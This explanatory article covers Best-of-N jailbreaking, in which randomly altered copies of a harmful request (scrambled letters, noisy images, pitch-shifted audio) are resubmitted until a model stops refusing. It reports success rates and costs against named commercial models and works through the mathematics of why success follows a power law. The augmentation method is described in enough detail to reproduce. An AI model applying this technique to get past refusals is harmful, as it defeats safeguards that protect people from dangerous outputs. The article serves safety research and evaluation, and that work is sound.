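# Best-of-N jailbreaking: how repeated attempts with altered prompts get past a model's refusals, and how success grows with their number

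## Safety training, random outputs and repeated attempts

Best-of-N jailbreaking is a way to get a language model to give an answer that its developers trained it to withhold. An attacker makes randomly altered copies of one harmful request and sends them one at a time, stopping when a copy gets a harmful answer or when N copies have failed. The alterations are crude, such as changed capitals or added noise, and leave the meaning of the request recognizable. Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced the method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024) and found that it worked on every leading model they tried, with a success rate that rose along a regular curve as N grew. The method works because a model's refusal is partly a matter of chance, so an attacker who can try thousands of times is far more likely to succeed than one who tries once.

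### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text. This does not teach it to refuse requests, so developers train it to do so afterward. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model on those ratings. Another is adversarial training, in which developers write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, point out that human ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete, and that attackers routinely devise attacks that the training did not cover. These techniques give the model a learned tendency to refuse rather than a rule that a developer could inspect and certify.

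A jailbreak is an attempt to get around that tendency. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a jailbreak in its glossary as an attack by the model's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The report also sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system fully and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the responses. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they use the same interface as ordinary customers.

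Best-of-N jailbreaking is black-box in a strict sense. The attacker sees finished answers and never the probabilities that the model assigned to its words.

### Why a refusal is a probability

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore diverge at any token. Each token also affects the probabilities of later ones, so an early difference tends to grow.

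Temperature (T) controls how random the draws are. If a token has score z, its probability is proportional to exp(z/T). In an invented example, an answer can open with only two words, a refusing word that has a 99% chance at T = 1 and a complying word that has a 1% chance, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of the refusing word. Raising T to 2 halves the scores, which takes the square root of the odds. They fall to about 10 to 1, and the complying word comes up about 9% of the time. Lowering T to 0.5 squares the original odds, to 9,801 to 1. As T approaches zero, the model takes the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding.

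Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, cite earlier work showing that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of an answer, so randomly sampling one unsafe token there may determine the rest of the answer. They collected the prompts that seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each at the high temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of the samples were still refusals, but for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten was a coherent answer that did not refuse. Some of these answers were harmless, because the test sets included harmless prompts that models sometimes refuse needlessly.

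Models also respond inconsistently to some harmful prompts at lower temperatures. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, at four temperatures from 0 to 1. A second model labeled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Across all four temperatures, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. At temperature 1 alone, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. At temperature 0, where the answer should be the same every time, it was still 4.9% to 12.0%, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the graphics processors and inconsistent labeling.

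These figures probably overstate how inconsistent refusals of dangerous requests are. In Larsen's set, the inconsistency was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, while responses to prompts about self-harm hardly wavered. A higher temperature also doesn't reliably produce more harmful answers. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the more random answers were less coherent. Still, "the model refuses this request" means only that it refuses most of the time, and its refusal rate can be measured.

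### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the single-attempt success probability, the chance that one attempt at a given request draws a harmful answer. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

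Suppose each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.001 of success. A tester who tries the request once has a 99.9% chance of seeing a refusal and may well record the model as safe. The chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, about 63% after 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1000), and above 99.99% after 10,000. A thousand attempts yield one success on average, but they don't guarantee one, because some series yield two or three and about 37% yield none.

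Attempts are independent if none of them changes the odds of any other. That is a fair description when each attempt opens a new conversation and the model remembers nothing of the last one. It stops being accurate if the provider notices the series and blocks the account, or if the attacker keeps sending the identical prompt at temperature 0. In the second case every answer will be the same, apart from small rounding effects, so repeating the prompt adds almost nothing to the chance of success. Attempts are also not independent when attackers learn as they go. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers given ten tries at prompt injection, a related attack using inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, still succeed about half the time against major models. Under the formula, that implies a chance of about 7% per try, but the odds do not stay the same from one try to the next when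 a person studies each failure before writing the next attempt.

The altered copies in a best-of-N attack have different chances of success. The formula still holds if the attacker draws each alteration independently from the same random source, with p as the average chance over all the copies the source could produce. For a particular list of prompts with known chances p₁, p₂ and so on, the exact expression is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this expression for a wider problem than jailbreaking, which is estimating how likely a model is to misbehave at least once over all the queries it will receive after release. They found many queries whose chance of producing the unwanted behavior was below 1% but above zero, including jailbreak prompts that the model refused on most tries. *Estimating Rare Events in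 Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) observes that, at the scale on which people now use these models, low-probability events can eventually become certainties.

### Rare inputs and rare samples

A small p can have two causes. One is input rarity, which in an attack means that random alterations seldom produce a prompt that the model is fairly likely to answer harmfully. For example, a model might answer "Canberra" to almost every way of typing a question about Australia's capital, but answer "Sydney" every time it sees one odd misspelling. The wrong answer is rare because the misspelling is rare.

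Suppose someone repeatedly asks a model to name a color, using the same words each time, and it says "blue" nearly every time and "ochre" once in a thousand. Because the prompt is fixed, the rare answer comes entirely from random sampling. Harmful answers can be rare in the same way, and sampling rarity is how seldom the model gives one in response to a fixed prompt.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often random strings of tokens make very small language models output a chosen token. They ran the models at temperature 0, so the same input always gave the same output and rarity came only from the inputs. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and had to run about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type through each model to find the true values. They care about such rare outputs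 because an input's rarity in ordinary use is little protection once somebody searches for it.

Most attacks mix input rarity and sampling rarity. Suppose one altered copy in a hundred is promising, the model answers a promising copy harmfully one time in ten, and the other copies never work. Then p is 0.001. But p is also 0.001 if every copy works one time in a thousand. An attacker who sends each copy only once faces the same odds in both cases, and the two can't be distinguished from a record of successes and failures. They call for different remedies, however, because greedy decoding would remove sampling rarity but leave most input rarity in place.

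### From one request to a test set

To get one figure for a whole model, researchers run the attack on a set of harmful requests. The attack success rate, ASR@N, is the share of those requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Putting the average p into the formula above gives the wrong ASR@N when p varies between requests. For example, if one request has p = 0.002 and the model never answers the other harmfully, the average p is 0.001, and the formula gives 63% after 1,000 attempts. The true expected ASR@1,000 is about 43%, and ASR@N can never exceed 50% for these two requests.

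The requests usually come from HarmBench, a public test set. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built it because earlier studies had each used their own tests, so nobody could compare the results. They summarized the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies and wrote descriptions of 510 behaviors that would break laws or widely held norms. Of these, 200 are "standard" behaviors, which are requests that need no accompanying document or image. Hughes and colleagues used 159 direct requests from the test portion of this group, so one request changes their success rate by about 0.6 percentage points.

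Mazeika and colleagues had defined attack success rate differently, as the share of test prompts that elicit the behavior, and they assumed greedy decoding to save effort. That assumption hides harmful answers that appear only rarely under random sampling. If a model would answer a request harmfully one time in fifty but refuses under greedy decoding, the request is scored as a refusal.

A judge, either a person or a program, must also classify each answer as harmful or not. Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade each answer using HarmBench's grading instructions, and then read every flagged answer themselves. They needed this manual check because N attempts give the judge N chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake, and one such mistake is enough to count the attack on that request as a success.

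### Work before December 2024

Before Best-of-N jailbreaking was introduced, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing decoding settings such as temperature was enough to undo much of the safety training in open models. Hughes and colleagues describe that work as similar to their own repeated sampling.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the study closest in method to Best-of-N jailbreaking, was not about safety. It gave models up to 10,000 independent tries at problems in mathematics and programming and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one try solved. ASR@N is the same measure with harmful answers counted instead of correct solutions. On a set of real software bugs, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one try to 56% with 250. The smallest absolute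 gains could be the largest in proportion, as when a weak model's coverage of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% to 7.1% over 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues also noted that a model which gives every possible text some probability above zero must eventually reach full coverage. For refusals as well as for problem-solving, the practical question is therefore how far a feasible number of tries raises the success rate.

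Their study also shows why the name "best of N" can mislead. In most of the literature it means generating N answers and having a scoring model pick the best one to show the user, which makes the scoring model the limiting factor. On one set of mathematics problems, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. When a scoring model or a majority vote had to select the answer, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. In best-of-N jailbreaking nobody ranks the answers, and the attacker stops at the first success. The attacker still has to recognize that success, but telling a refusal from a harmful answer is usually easier than telling a correct proof from a plausible wrong one.

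In November 2024, Vega, Huang and colleagues combined the two lines of work in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They tried 25 random alterations of each harmful prompt on 17 models and found that even this small number raised success rates noticeably. A month later, Hughes and colleagues made as many as 10,000 attempts per request, on commercial models as well as open ones, and with images and speech as well as text. The peer-reviewed version, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

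## How the attack works and what it achieved on text, images and speech

In the procedure that Hughes and colleagues published, the attacker applies a random combination of augmentations to a request, sends the altered copy and has a judge classify the answer. After each failure, the attacker returns to the original request and draws a new combination, until one attempt succeeds or N have failed.

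Each attempt is independent. The attacker doesn't study the refusals or build on an altered prompt that nearly worked, so the attempts can run in any order or all at once. Most other automated jailbreaks use more information to guide their search. Some use gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of the input would shift the model's output, and computing them requires a copy of the model. Others adjust the prompt step by step to make a complying answer more probable, which works only if the provider discloses word probabilities. Still others use a second language model to improve the prompt based on each refusal. Best-of-N jailbreaking needs only a verdict on each finished answer, which the attacker uses only to know when to stop.

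### What the augmentations change

For text, Hughes and colleagues scrambled letters, switched capitals at random and added noise to individual characters. They gave each copy of the prompt a fresh random mixture of these changes.

For images, the researchers wrote the request as words inside a picture, over a background of randomly placed colored blocks, and varied features such as the words' font, size, color and position. They kept the spelling intact and sent the same line of ordinary text with every picture, so only the picture's appearance changed between attempts.

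For speech, people recorded all 159 requests aloud. The augmentations then changed the speed, pitch and volume of each recording and added background noise or music. Models that take images or speech generally withstood any single augmentation, but repeatedly sampling random combinations produced harmful answers.

The altered request must remain intelligible. If the model can't tell what the attacker is asking for, it will answer some other question or ask for clarification, which doesn't help the attacker even if the model doesn't refuse. But a copy that barely differs from the original will usually meet the same refusal, so the useful augmentations lie between these extremes. Text allows many such changes because a model reads tokens rather than letters. Changing a capital or swapping two letters can break a familiar word into several less familiar tokens, so a copy that looks only slightly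 careless to a person can be a considerably different input to the model.

Hughes and colleagues did little to optimize their choice of augmentations, so an attacker who chose them more carefully might have achieved higher success rates.

### Results on text

Hughes and colleagues attacked eight models from 2024, which their makers have since replaced several times. They made up to 10,000 attempts per request at temperature 1, and the success rate was about 50% or higher on every model, including a version of Meta's Llama 3 with an added defense. The table gives these results for the strongest model they tested from each of three companies, along with the image and speech results for the same models.

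| Model | Text, N = 10,000 | Images, N = 7,200 | Speech, N = 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 78% | 33% | takes no speech |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When each request was sent once without augmentation, only one of 159 (0.6%) succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about 124 of the 159 requests. Hughes and colleagues measured the Gemini figure with Google's optional safety filter turned off, because an attacker would turn it off too.

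On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within 100 attempts. On the Gemini models, only 22% to 30% did. The attack success rate at N = 100 was 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the Gemini range implies a rate of roughly 11% to 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A test limited to 100 attempts would have exaggerated the difference between these two models, because the attack succeeded about three times as often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at N = 100 but only about one and a half times as often at N = 10,000.

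The figures for smaller N are averages over simulated runs, because running the whole attack many times would have cost too much. Hughes and colleagues simulated the runs by putting the recorded attempts on each request in 100 random orders. If the record for one request holds 999 failures and one success, the success will land among the first 100 attempts in about a tenth of the orders, so this request adds about 0.1 to the average number of successes at N = 100.

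The attack on GPT-4o with N = 100 cost about $9 and reached a success rate of 50%. If the $9 covers the whole test set, as the success rate reported with it suggests, each request cost about six cents. Continuing to N = 10,000 would cost well under a hundred times as much, because half of the requests have already succeeded by attempt 100 and need no more attempts. Almost anyone with an account could therefore afford the first hundred attempts, and a modestly funded attacker could afford the full attack.

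Hughes and colleagues added OpenAI's o1 to their results later. The abstract of the version they posted in December 2024 does not list it among the models. In the NeurIPS version, they call the attack "similarly effective" on reasoning models like o1, even though these models work through intermediate steps before answering, which might have helped them recognize a harmful request behind odd spelling.

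In an online discussion of the paper, Hughes and colleagues reported a success rate of 69.2% after 3,000 attempts on the smaller o1-mini, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model without the reasoning training. They concluded that this training helps a bit. That is plausible, but the two models may differ in other ways that affect refusals, and the researchers had only briefly checked the o1-mini answers by hand. The curve for o1-mini resembled the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, so a model can reach that level of resistance without reasoning training.

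### Results on images and speech

On GPT-4o, the attack worked less well with images than with text. With 7,200 attempts per request, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 87% of requests using text and 56% using images. The image attack's success also varied widely between two Anthropic models, from 33% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 88% on the earlier Claude 3 Opus.

The attack's higher failure rate on images does not show that models are safer when they read from pictures. The image attack used different augmentations, so the comparison mixes the effect of the medium with the effect of the particular changes. Some attempts may also have failed because the model misread the words, especially on GPT-4o, which received the pictures at a low level of detail. If the same model also accepts text, an attacker can use that instead, so the higher failure rate on images gives no protection.

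The speech attack succeeded for 59% of requests on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 71% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model. It also succeeded for 71% on the speech version of GPT-4o, which powered ChatGPT's voice mode, and 87% on DiVA, an open model built on Llama 3. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate was about ten percentage points higher for speech than for text with the same number of attempts, so the easiest medium to attack varies by model. Hughes and colleagues also tried numerous more elaborate attacks on speech models, but these failed.

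Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the speech experiments on twelve models for *JALMBench*, a set of tests for models that accept speech. They converted 246 harmful requests to speech with a synthetic voice and made 600 altered recordings of each, using the same kinds of audio changes as the original experiments. The unaltered spoken requests succeeded 21.5% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for the same requests in writing. Training a model to refuse written requests evidently doesn't carry over completely to speech.

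Peng and colleagues also tried an attack that applies one kind of audio edit at a time. GPT-4o's audio version, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DiVA resisted the single edits well but often failed against random combinations of edits. They attributed this to the combined edits being more complex. The number of attempts could also explain much of the difference, because the single-edit attack had only 18 recordings per request and the best-of-N attack had 600. If every recording had the same 0.5% chance of success, 18 attempts would succeed about 9% of the time and 600 attempts about 95% of the time.

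### Which augmentations and which requests succeed

An attacker who knew in advance which augmentations work would need far fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues looked for a pattern that would predict this but did not find one. For text, they showed models a list of altered prompts that had succeeded and a list of prompts that had not, and asked them to describe each list, but the descriptions showed no notable difference. For speech, they could analyze the augmentations more directly because these are numerical settings such as speed and pitch. They again found no significant relationship between the augmentation that succeeded and the content of the request.

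The text analysis is a fairly weak test, since a model's description of two lists could easily miss a pattern that matters inside the network. Still, the result fits the idea that the attack relies on variety rather than a few special spellings. If so, a developer can't stop it by training the model on a short list of successful prompts, because the next successful prompt will probably look different.

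A request that took many attempts on one company's model usually took comparatively many on another's. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests for each model by the number of attempts needed for the first success, with those that never succeeded tied for last. They compared the models' rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. For most pairs of models, the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8.

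The true agreement may be closer than these correlations suggest, because the measure of difficulty depends partly on luck. A request with p = 0.001 might succeed on attempt 50 in one run and on attempt 3,000 in the next, so even two runs on the same model would not rank the requests identically. This randomness tends to lower the correlations.

When Hughes and colleagues correlated the logarithms of the numbers of attempts instead of the ranks, the correlations between models were lower. A developer could use results from one model to guess which requests will succeed first on another, but would learn much less about how many attempts they will need. Correlations between the version of Llama with the added defense and the other models were also lower, at 0.3 to 0.5, so that defense seems to have changed which requests were hard as well as how hard they were.

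Hughes and colleagues found that combining the method with other attacks raised the success rate and often cut the number of attempts needed more than tenfold.

### Tests on newer models

Before publishing, Hughes and colleagues told other leading AI companies about the attack through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They released their code with the paper. Developers have therefore had since 2024 to prepare, so the success rates from that year don't show how well the attack would work on a current model. The attack has been repeated on later models, but these tests are scattered and measured different things.

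Feng, Liu and colleagues ran the experiment most similar to the original text one in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). They randomly changed letters and capitalization in 159 HarmBench requests and tested two models, including GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. After 200 attempts per request, the success rate was 83% according to one automatic judge and 76% according to another. After 1,000 attempts, it was 92.6% and 88.6%.

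These rates are about as high as GPT-4o-mini's, which was near 90% after 3,000 attempts. The comparison is rough because the two teams judged answers differently, but it provides no evidence that OpenAI's small models had become harder to attack by this method in the intervening months. It is weaker evidence about the company's larger models, which may have had different safety training.

Feng and colleagues also compared random augmentation with two attacks that use a language model trained to write jailbreaks. One adds a specially written ending to the request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, it was more successful than random augmentation on the first attempt, but random augmentation, whose attempts are more varied, had overtaken it by attempt 15. After 1,000 attempts, the trained attacker's success rate was 75.2%, compared with 92.6% for random augmentation under the same judge. The other trained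 attacker, which rewrites the request using a variety of strategies, beat both and had reached almost 99% after 200 attempts.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether larger commercial models from 2025 would reproduce copyrighted books from their training data. In August and September of that year, they gave four models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers ran a best-of-N attack on them with a limit of 10,000 attempts, altering only the instruction and leaving the passage from the book unchanged.

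For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the attack needed 258 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. This twentyfold difference comes from only one run on each model. The number of attempts before a first success varies so much that two models with the same chance of success per attempt would differ by a factor of twenty or more about one time in ten.

The models differed more clearly after the first success. Once an attempt had worked, Ahmed and colleagues repeatedly asked the model to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly the whole book, with 95.8% of the text matching almost word for word, while GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter and refused to go on. The attacker obtained about 24 times as much text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet as from GPT-4.1, but a success rate would count the two cases equally because it measures only whether an attacker got through at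 all.

In experiments on open models, Larsen found that refusals were unusually inconsistent for requests involving copyright, so the number of attempts needed for a novel may not carry over to other requests, such as those for help with a weapon. The book experiment does show that random augmentation still defeated refusals in two leading companies' commercial products about nine months after the attack became public. The researchers notified the companies in September 2025, and their procedure still worked on some of the systems when they checked again on December 9.

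Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, made up to 10,000 attempts per request, as in the original study, but on open-weight models from 2024 with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Instead of altering the spelling, most of these experiments added random noise to the numerical form of the input, which an outside customer of a commercial model couldn't do. Biroli set the strength of the noise separately for each model so that a typical attempt would succeed between 1% and 5% of the time. This is sensible for studying how success grows with N, but the success rates depend on the chosen noise and so don't measure how resistant the models are.

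No published study appears to have repeated the original text attack, with its 10,000 attempts per request, on the leading models of 2026. The nearest evidence is a broader study of automated attacks, in which Franco (2026) used four families of jailbreak technique against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. The campaign made hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models re-examined every apparent success. Franco concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This is good evidence that persistence still worked against models of mid-2026, but the conclusion covers all four families together, so it doesn't show how well random changes to spelling would work on their own.

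## The power law in the number of attempts and where it comes from

Hughes and colleagues found that one short formula describes how the attack success rate grew with N on most of the models they attacked, whether with text, images or speech:

−log(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are positive numbers that the researchers fit separately for each model and medium. The right-hand side is a power law, so every tenfold increase in N divides it by 10^b. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, it is a straight line with slope −b.

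The power law holds for the negative logarithm of the success rate, −log(ASR), which is about 2.3 when the success rate is 10%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 90%, and approaches zero as the success rate approaches 100%. The success rate itself could not follow a rising power law for long, because it can't exceed 100%. Solving the formula for the success rate gives ASR@N = exp(−a·N^(−b)). This is an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of N, and it rises fastest where the success rate is about 37%.

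### How the formula was fitted

To find a and b, Hughes and colleagues averaged the success rates of their 100 simulated runs, took the negative logarithm and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes. They spaced the values of N evenly on the logarithmic scale so that the thousands of large values wouldn't dominate the fit, and they left out the first five data points. They reported that b was similar for many models, while a varied widely.

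Several of the same researchers, with others, later published fitted values for the text attack in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). They fit the same formula by a slightly different method. The last column of the table is 2^(1/b).

| Model | a | b | Growth in N that halves −log(ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.64 | 0.492 | 4-fold |
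| Claude 3 Opus | 2.63 | 0.448 | 5-fold |
| GPT-4o | 3.64 | 0.395 | 6-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.44 | 0.312 | 9-fold |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.16 | 0.303 | 10-fold |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.30 | 0.256 | 15-fold |

A modest difference in the exponent greatly changes how many attempts an attacker needs. Halving −log(ASR) takes four times as many attempts on GPT-4o-mini, where the exponent is 0.49, and fifteen times as many on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where it is 0.26.

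The evidence for a straight line is also weaker than the range of 10,000 attempts suggests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) fell from 0.89 at N = 100 to 0.25 at N = 10,000, less than a factor of four, and many smooth curves look nearly straight over so small a range. Hughes and colleagues call the behavior "power-law-like". For GPT-4o, their data fall slightly below the line at large N, so success rose a little faster than the formula implies.

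For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the data level off instead. The researchers attribute this to their manual review. The attack stopped as soon as the automatic judge flagged an answer, and if a person later overruled the judge, the researchers counted the request as a failure even though attempts remained.

### A worked example

Two points are enough to determine a and b. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates of 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000 correspond to −log(ASR) values of 0.892 and 0.248. The first value is 3.6 times the second, and N grew by a factor of 100 between them, so

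b = log(3.6) / log(100) ≈ 0.28

a = 0.892 × 100^b ≈ 3.2

With these values, the formula gives a success rate of about 62% at N = 1,000 and about 88% at N = 100,000. Both figures are illustrative, calculated from two published points rather than from the researchers' own fit.

For comparison, the observed rate at 1,000 attempts was 62.7%. The formula also comes within about half a percentage point of the observed rates at N = 50, 250, 500 and 7,200. These matches are weaker evidence for the formula than independent ones would be, because all the rates come from the same recorded attempts. The rates at N = 500 and N = 1,000, for example, mostly count the same successes.

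Nobody made 100,000 attempts per request, so the 88% cannot be checked against an observed result. The values that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for the same model give 91%, which means that the model would still refuse 9% of the requests instead of 12%. Both figures assume that the line stays straight beyond the data.

### Success rates and failure rates

People often describe the result as a power law in the failure rate, the share of requests that the model still refuses after N attempts. This is accurate only when nearly every request has succeeded. If F is the failure rate, the success rate is 1 − F, and

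−log(1 − F) = F + F²/2 + F³/3 + …

When F is small, the later terms hardly matter, and F and −log(ASR) are almost equal. At a failure rate of 0.10, −log(ASR) is 0.105. At 0.50 it is 0.69, and at 0.89, Gemini 1.5 Pro's failure rate after 100 attempts, it is 2.2. Feng and colleagues derived a power law for the failure rate itself and noted that it agrees with the original formula only when ASR is close to 1.

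Most of the published data lie outside that range, so the exponent depends on whether the power law is fitted to the failure rate or to −log(ASR). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same two points give an exponent of 0.21 for the failure rate and 0.28 for −log(ASR). For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rates of 11% at N = 100 and 50% at N = 10,000 give exponents of 0.12 and 0.25. The fitted b therefore overstates how quickly the failure rate fell over the numbers of attempts that the researchers tested.

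A power law in the failure rate also breaks down at small N. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extending it back to a single attempt gives an impossible failure rate of 158%, while the formula for −log(ASR) gives a success rate of 4%.

### Why a power law is surprising

Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that arithmetic seems to rule out a power law. If each independent attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls exponentially with N, and once it is small, −log(ASR) for that request falls exponentially too.

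An exponential decline is much faster than a power law in the long run. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that halving an exponentially falling failure rate always takes the same number of extra attempts, while under a power law the total number of attempts must grow by a fixed factor. For a request with p = 0.01, every 69 further attempts halve the chance of continued failure. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.28, the attacker must increase the total number of attempts about 12-fold for each halving.

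The failure rate of a test set is the average of these exponential curves, one for each request. Since each curve falls exponentially, we need to explain why their average falls so slowly.

Schaeffer and colleagues first checked that individual cases behave this way. They plotted each of the 159 HarmBench requests separately, along with 128 mathematics problems from Brown and colleagues' earlier work on repeated sampling, and found an exponential decline in every case. The mathematics data are the better test because the models made 10,000 attempts at each problem, even after solving it. The jailbreak data contain few successes per request because the attack stopped once it succeeded, so the exponential curve for jailbreaks rests mainly on the assumption that attempts are independent.

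### Three requests

The power law arises because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose a test set has three requests, with p = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The table gives the chance that the model still refuses each one after N attempts, and the average of the three.

| N | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
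| 1,000 | about 0 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.00005 | 0.000015 |

The chance that a model refuses a given request on all N attempts falls close to zero once N is well above 1/p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. But the average of this chance across requests falls only from 0.75 to 0.12 as N goes from 10 to 1,000, because p varies between requests. The easy requests mostly succeed early, so those still refused are increasingly the hard ones.

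Using the average p of 0.037 for all three requests would hide this effect. The failure rate after 100 attempts would be 0.02 instead of 0.42, because the easiest request contributes most of the average.

Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, the average failure rate drops by a factor of about 8,000, because even the hardest request is now likely to succeed and there is no harder one to keep the average high. From this point on, the average is one third of the hardest request's own exponential curve. Adding a fourth request with p = 0.0001 would keep the average at about 0.09 after 10,000 attempts and delay the steep drop by roughly a factor of ten.

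Biroli observed this collapse in an attack on a small open-weight model with 400 harmful prompts. The failure rate fell gradually at first. After somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the attack had succeeded on even the hardest prompt, and the decline became exponential. The exponent measured at each N jumped from about 2 to about 100. When Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets of the prompts, the collapse came later in larger subsets. A sudden fall in the failure rate can therefore result from a test set's limited size, without any change in how the model responds.

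Results on a real test set cannot follow a power law forever, because the set contains a finite number of requests. The original results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are still far from the point where the power law must break down, because about 35 of the 159 requests had not succeeded after 10,000 attempts.

### Which mixtures produce a power law

Three requests only roughly approximate a power law. A test set needs the right proportion of requests at each level of difficulty to produce a steady one.

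After N attempts, most requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded and most with p well below 1/N have not, so the failure rate is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If 40% of requests have p below 0.01, 20% below 0.001 and 10% below 0.0001, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the failure rate, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3.

Schaeffer and colleagues formalized this by proving a two-part theorem about the density of p, f(p), which describes how concentrated the requests are around each value of p.

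- If f(p) is approximately C·p^(b−1) when p is close to zero, for some positive constants C and b, then −log(ASR@N) is approximately C·Γ(b)·N^(−b) when N is large. Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(b) is a fixed number for any given b.
- Conversely, if −log(ASR@N) is approximately A·N^(−b) when N is large, then f(p) must be approximately (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1) when p is close to zero.

The converse needs some mild conditions. The density must be continuous near zero and not oscillate wildly there. There also can't be a share of requests with p exactly zero, because no number of attempts would ever succeed on them and the failure rate could not fall below that share.

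The main part of the proof is a short integral. The average failure rate over all requests is

∫ (1 − p)^N · f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

When N is large, (1 − p)^N is tiny unless p is around 1/N or smaller. Only the shape of f(p) near zero matters, and there (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np). Replacing f(p) with C·p^(b−1) gives

C · ∫ p^(b−1) · e^(−Np) dp.

The upper limit can now be infinity instead of 1, because the extra part is negligible. Substituting u = Np moves every N outside the integral:

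C · N^(−b) · ∫ u^(b−1) · e^(−u) du.

The remaining integral does not depend on N and is Γ(b) by definition, so the failure rate is approximately C·Γ(b)·N^(−b). When N is large, the failure rate is small, so −log(ASR) is nearly equal to it and follows the same power law.

We can check the theorem in the simple case where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then f(p) = 1, so C = 1 and b = 1, and the theorem gives a failure rate of about 1/N. The exact rate is 1/(N + 1).

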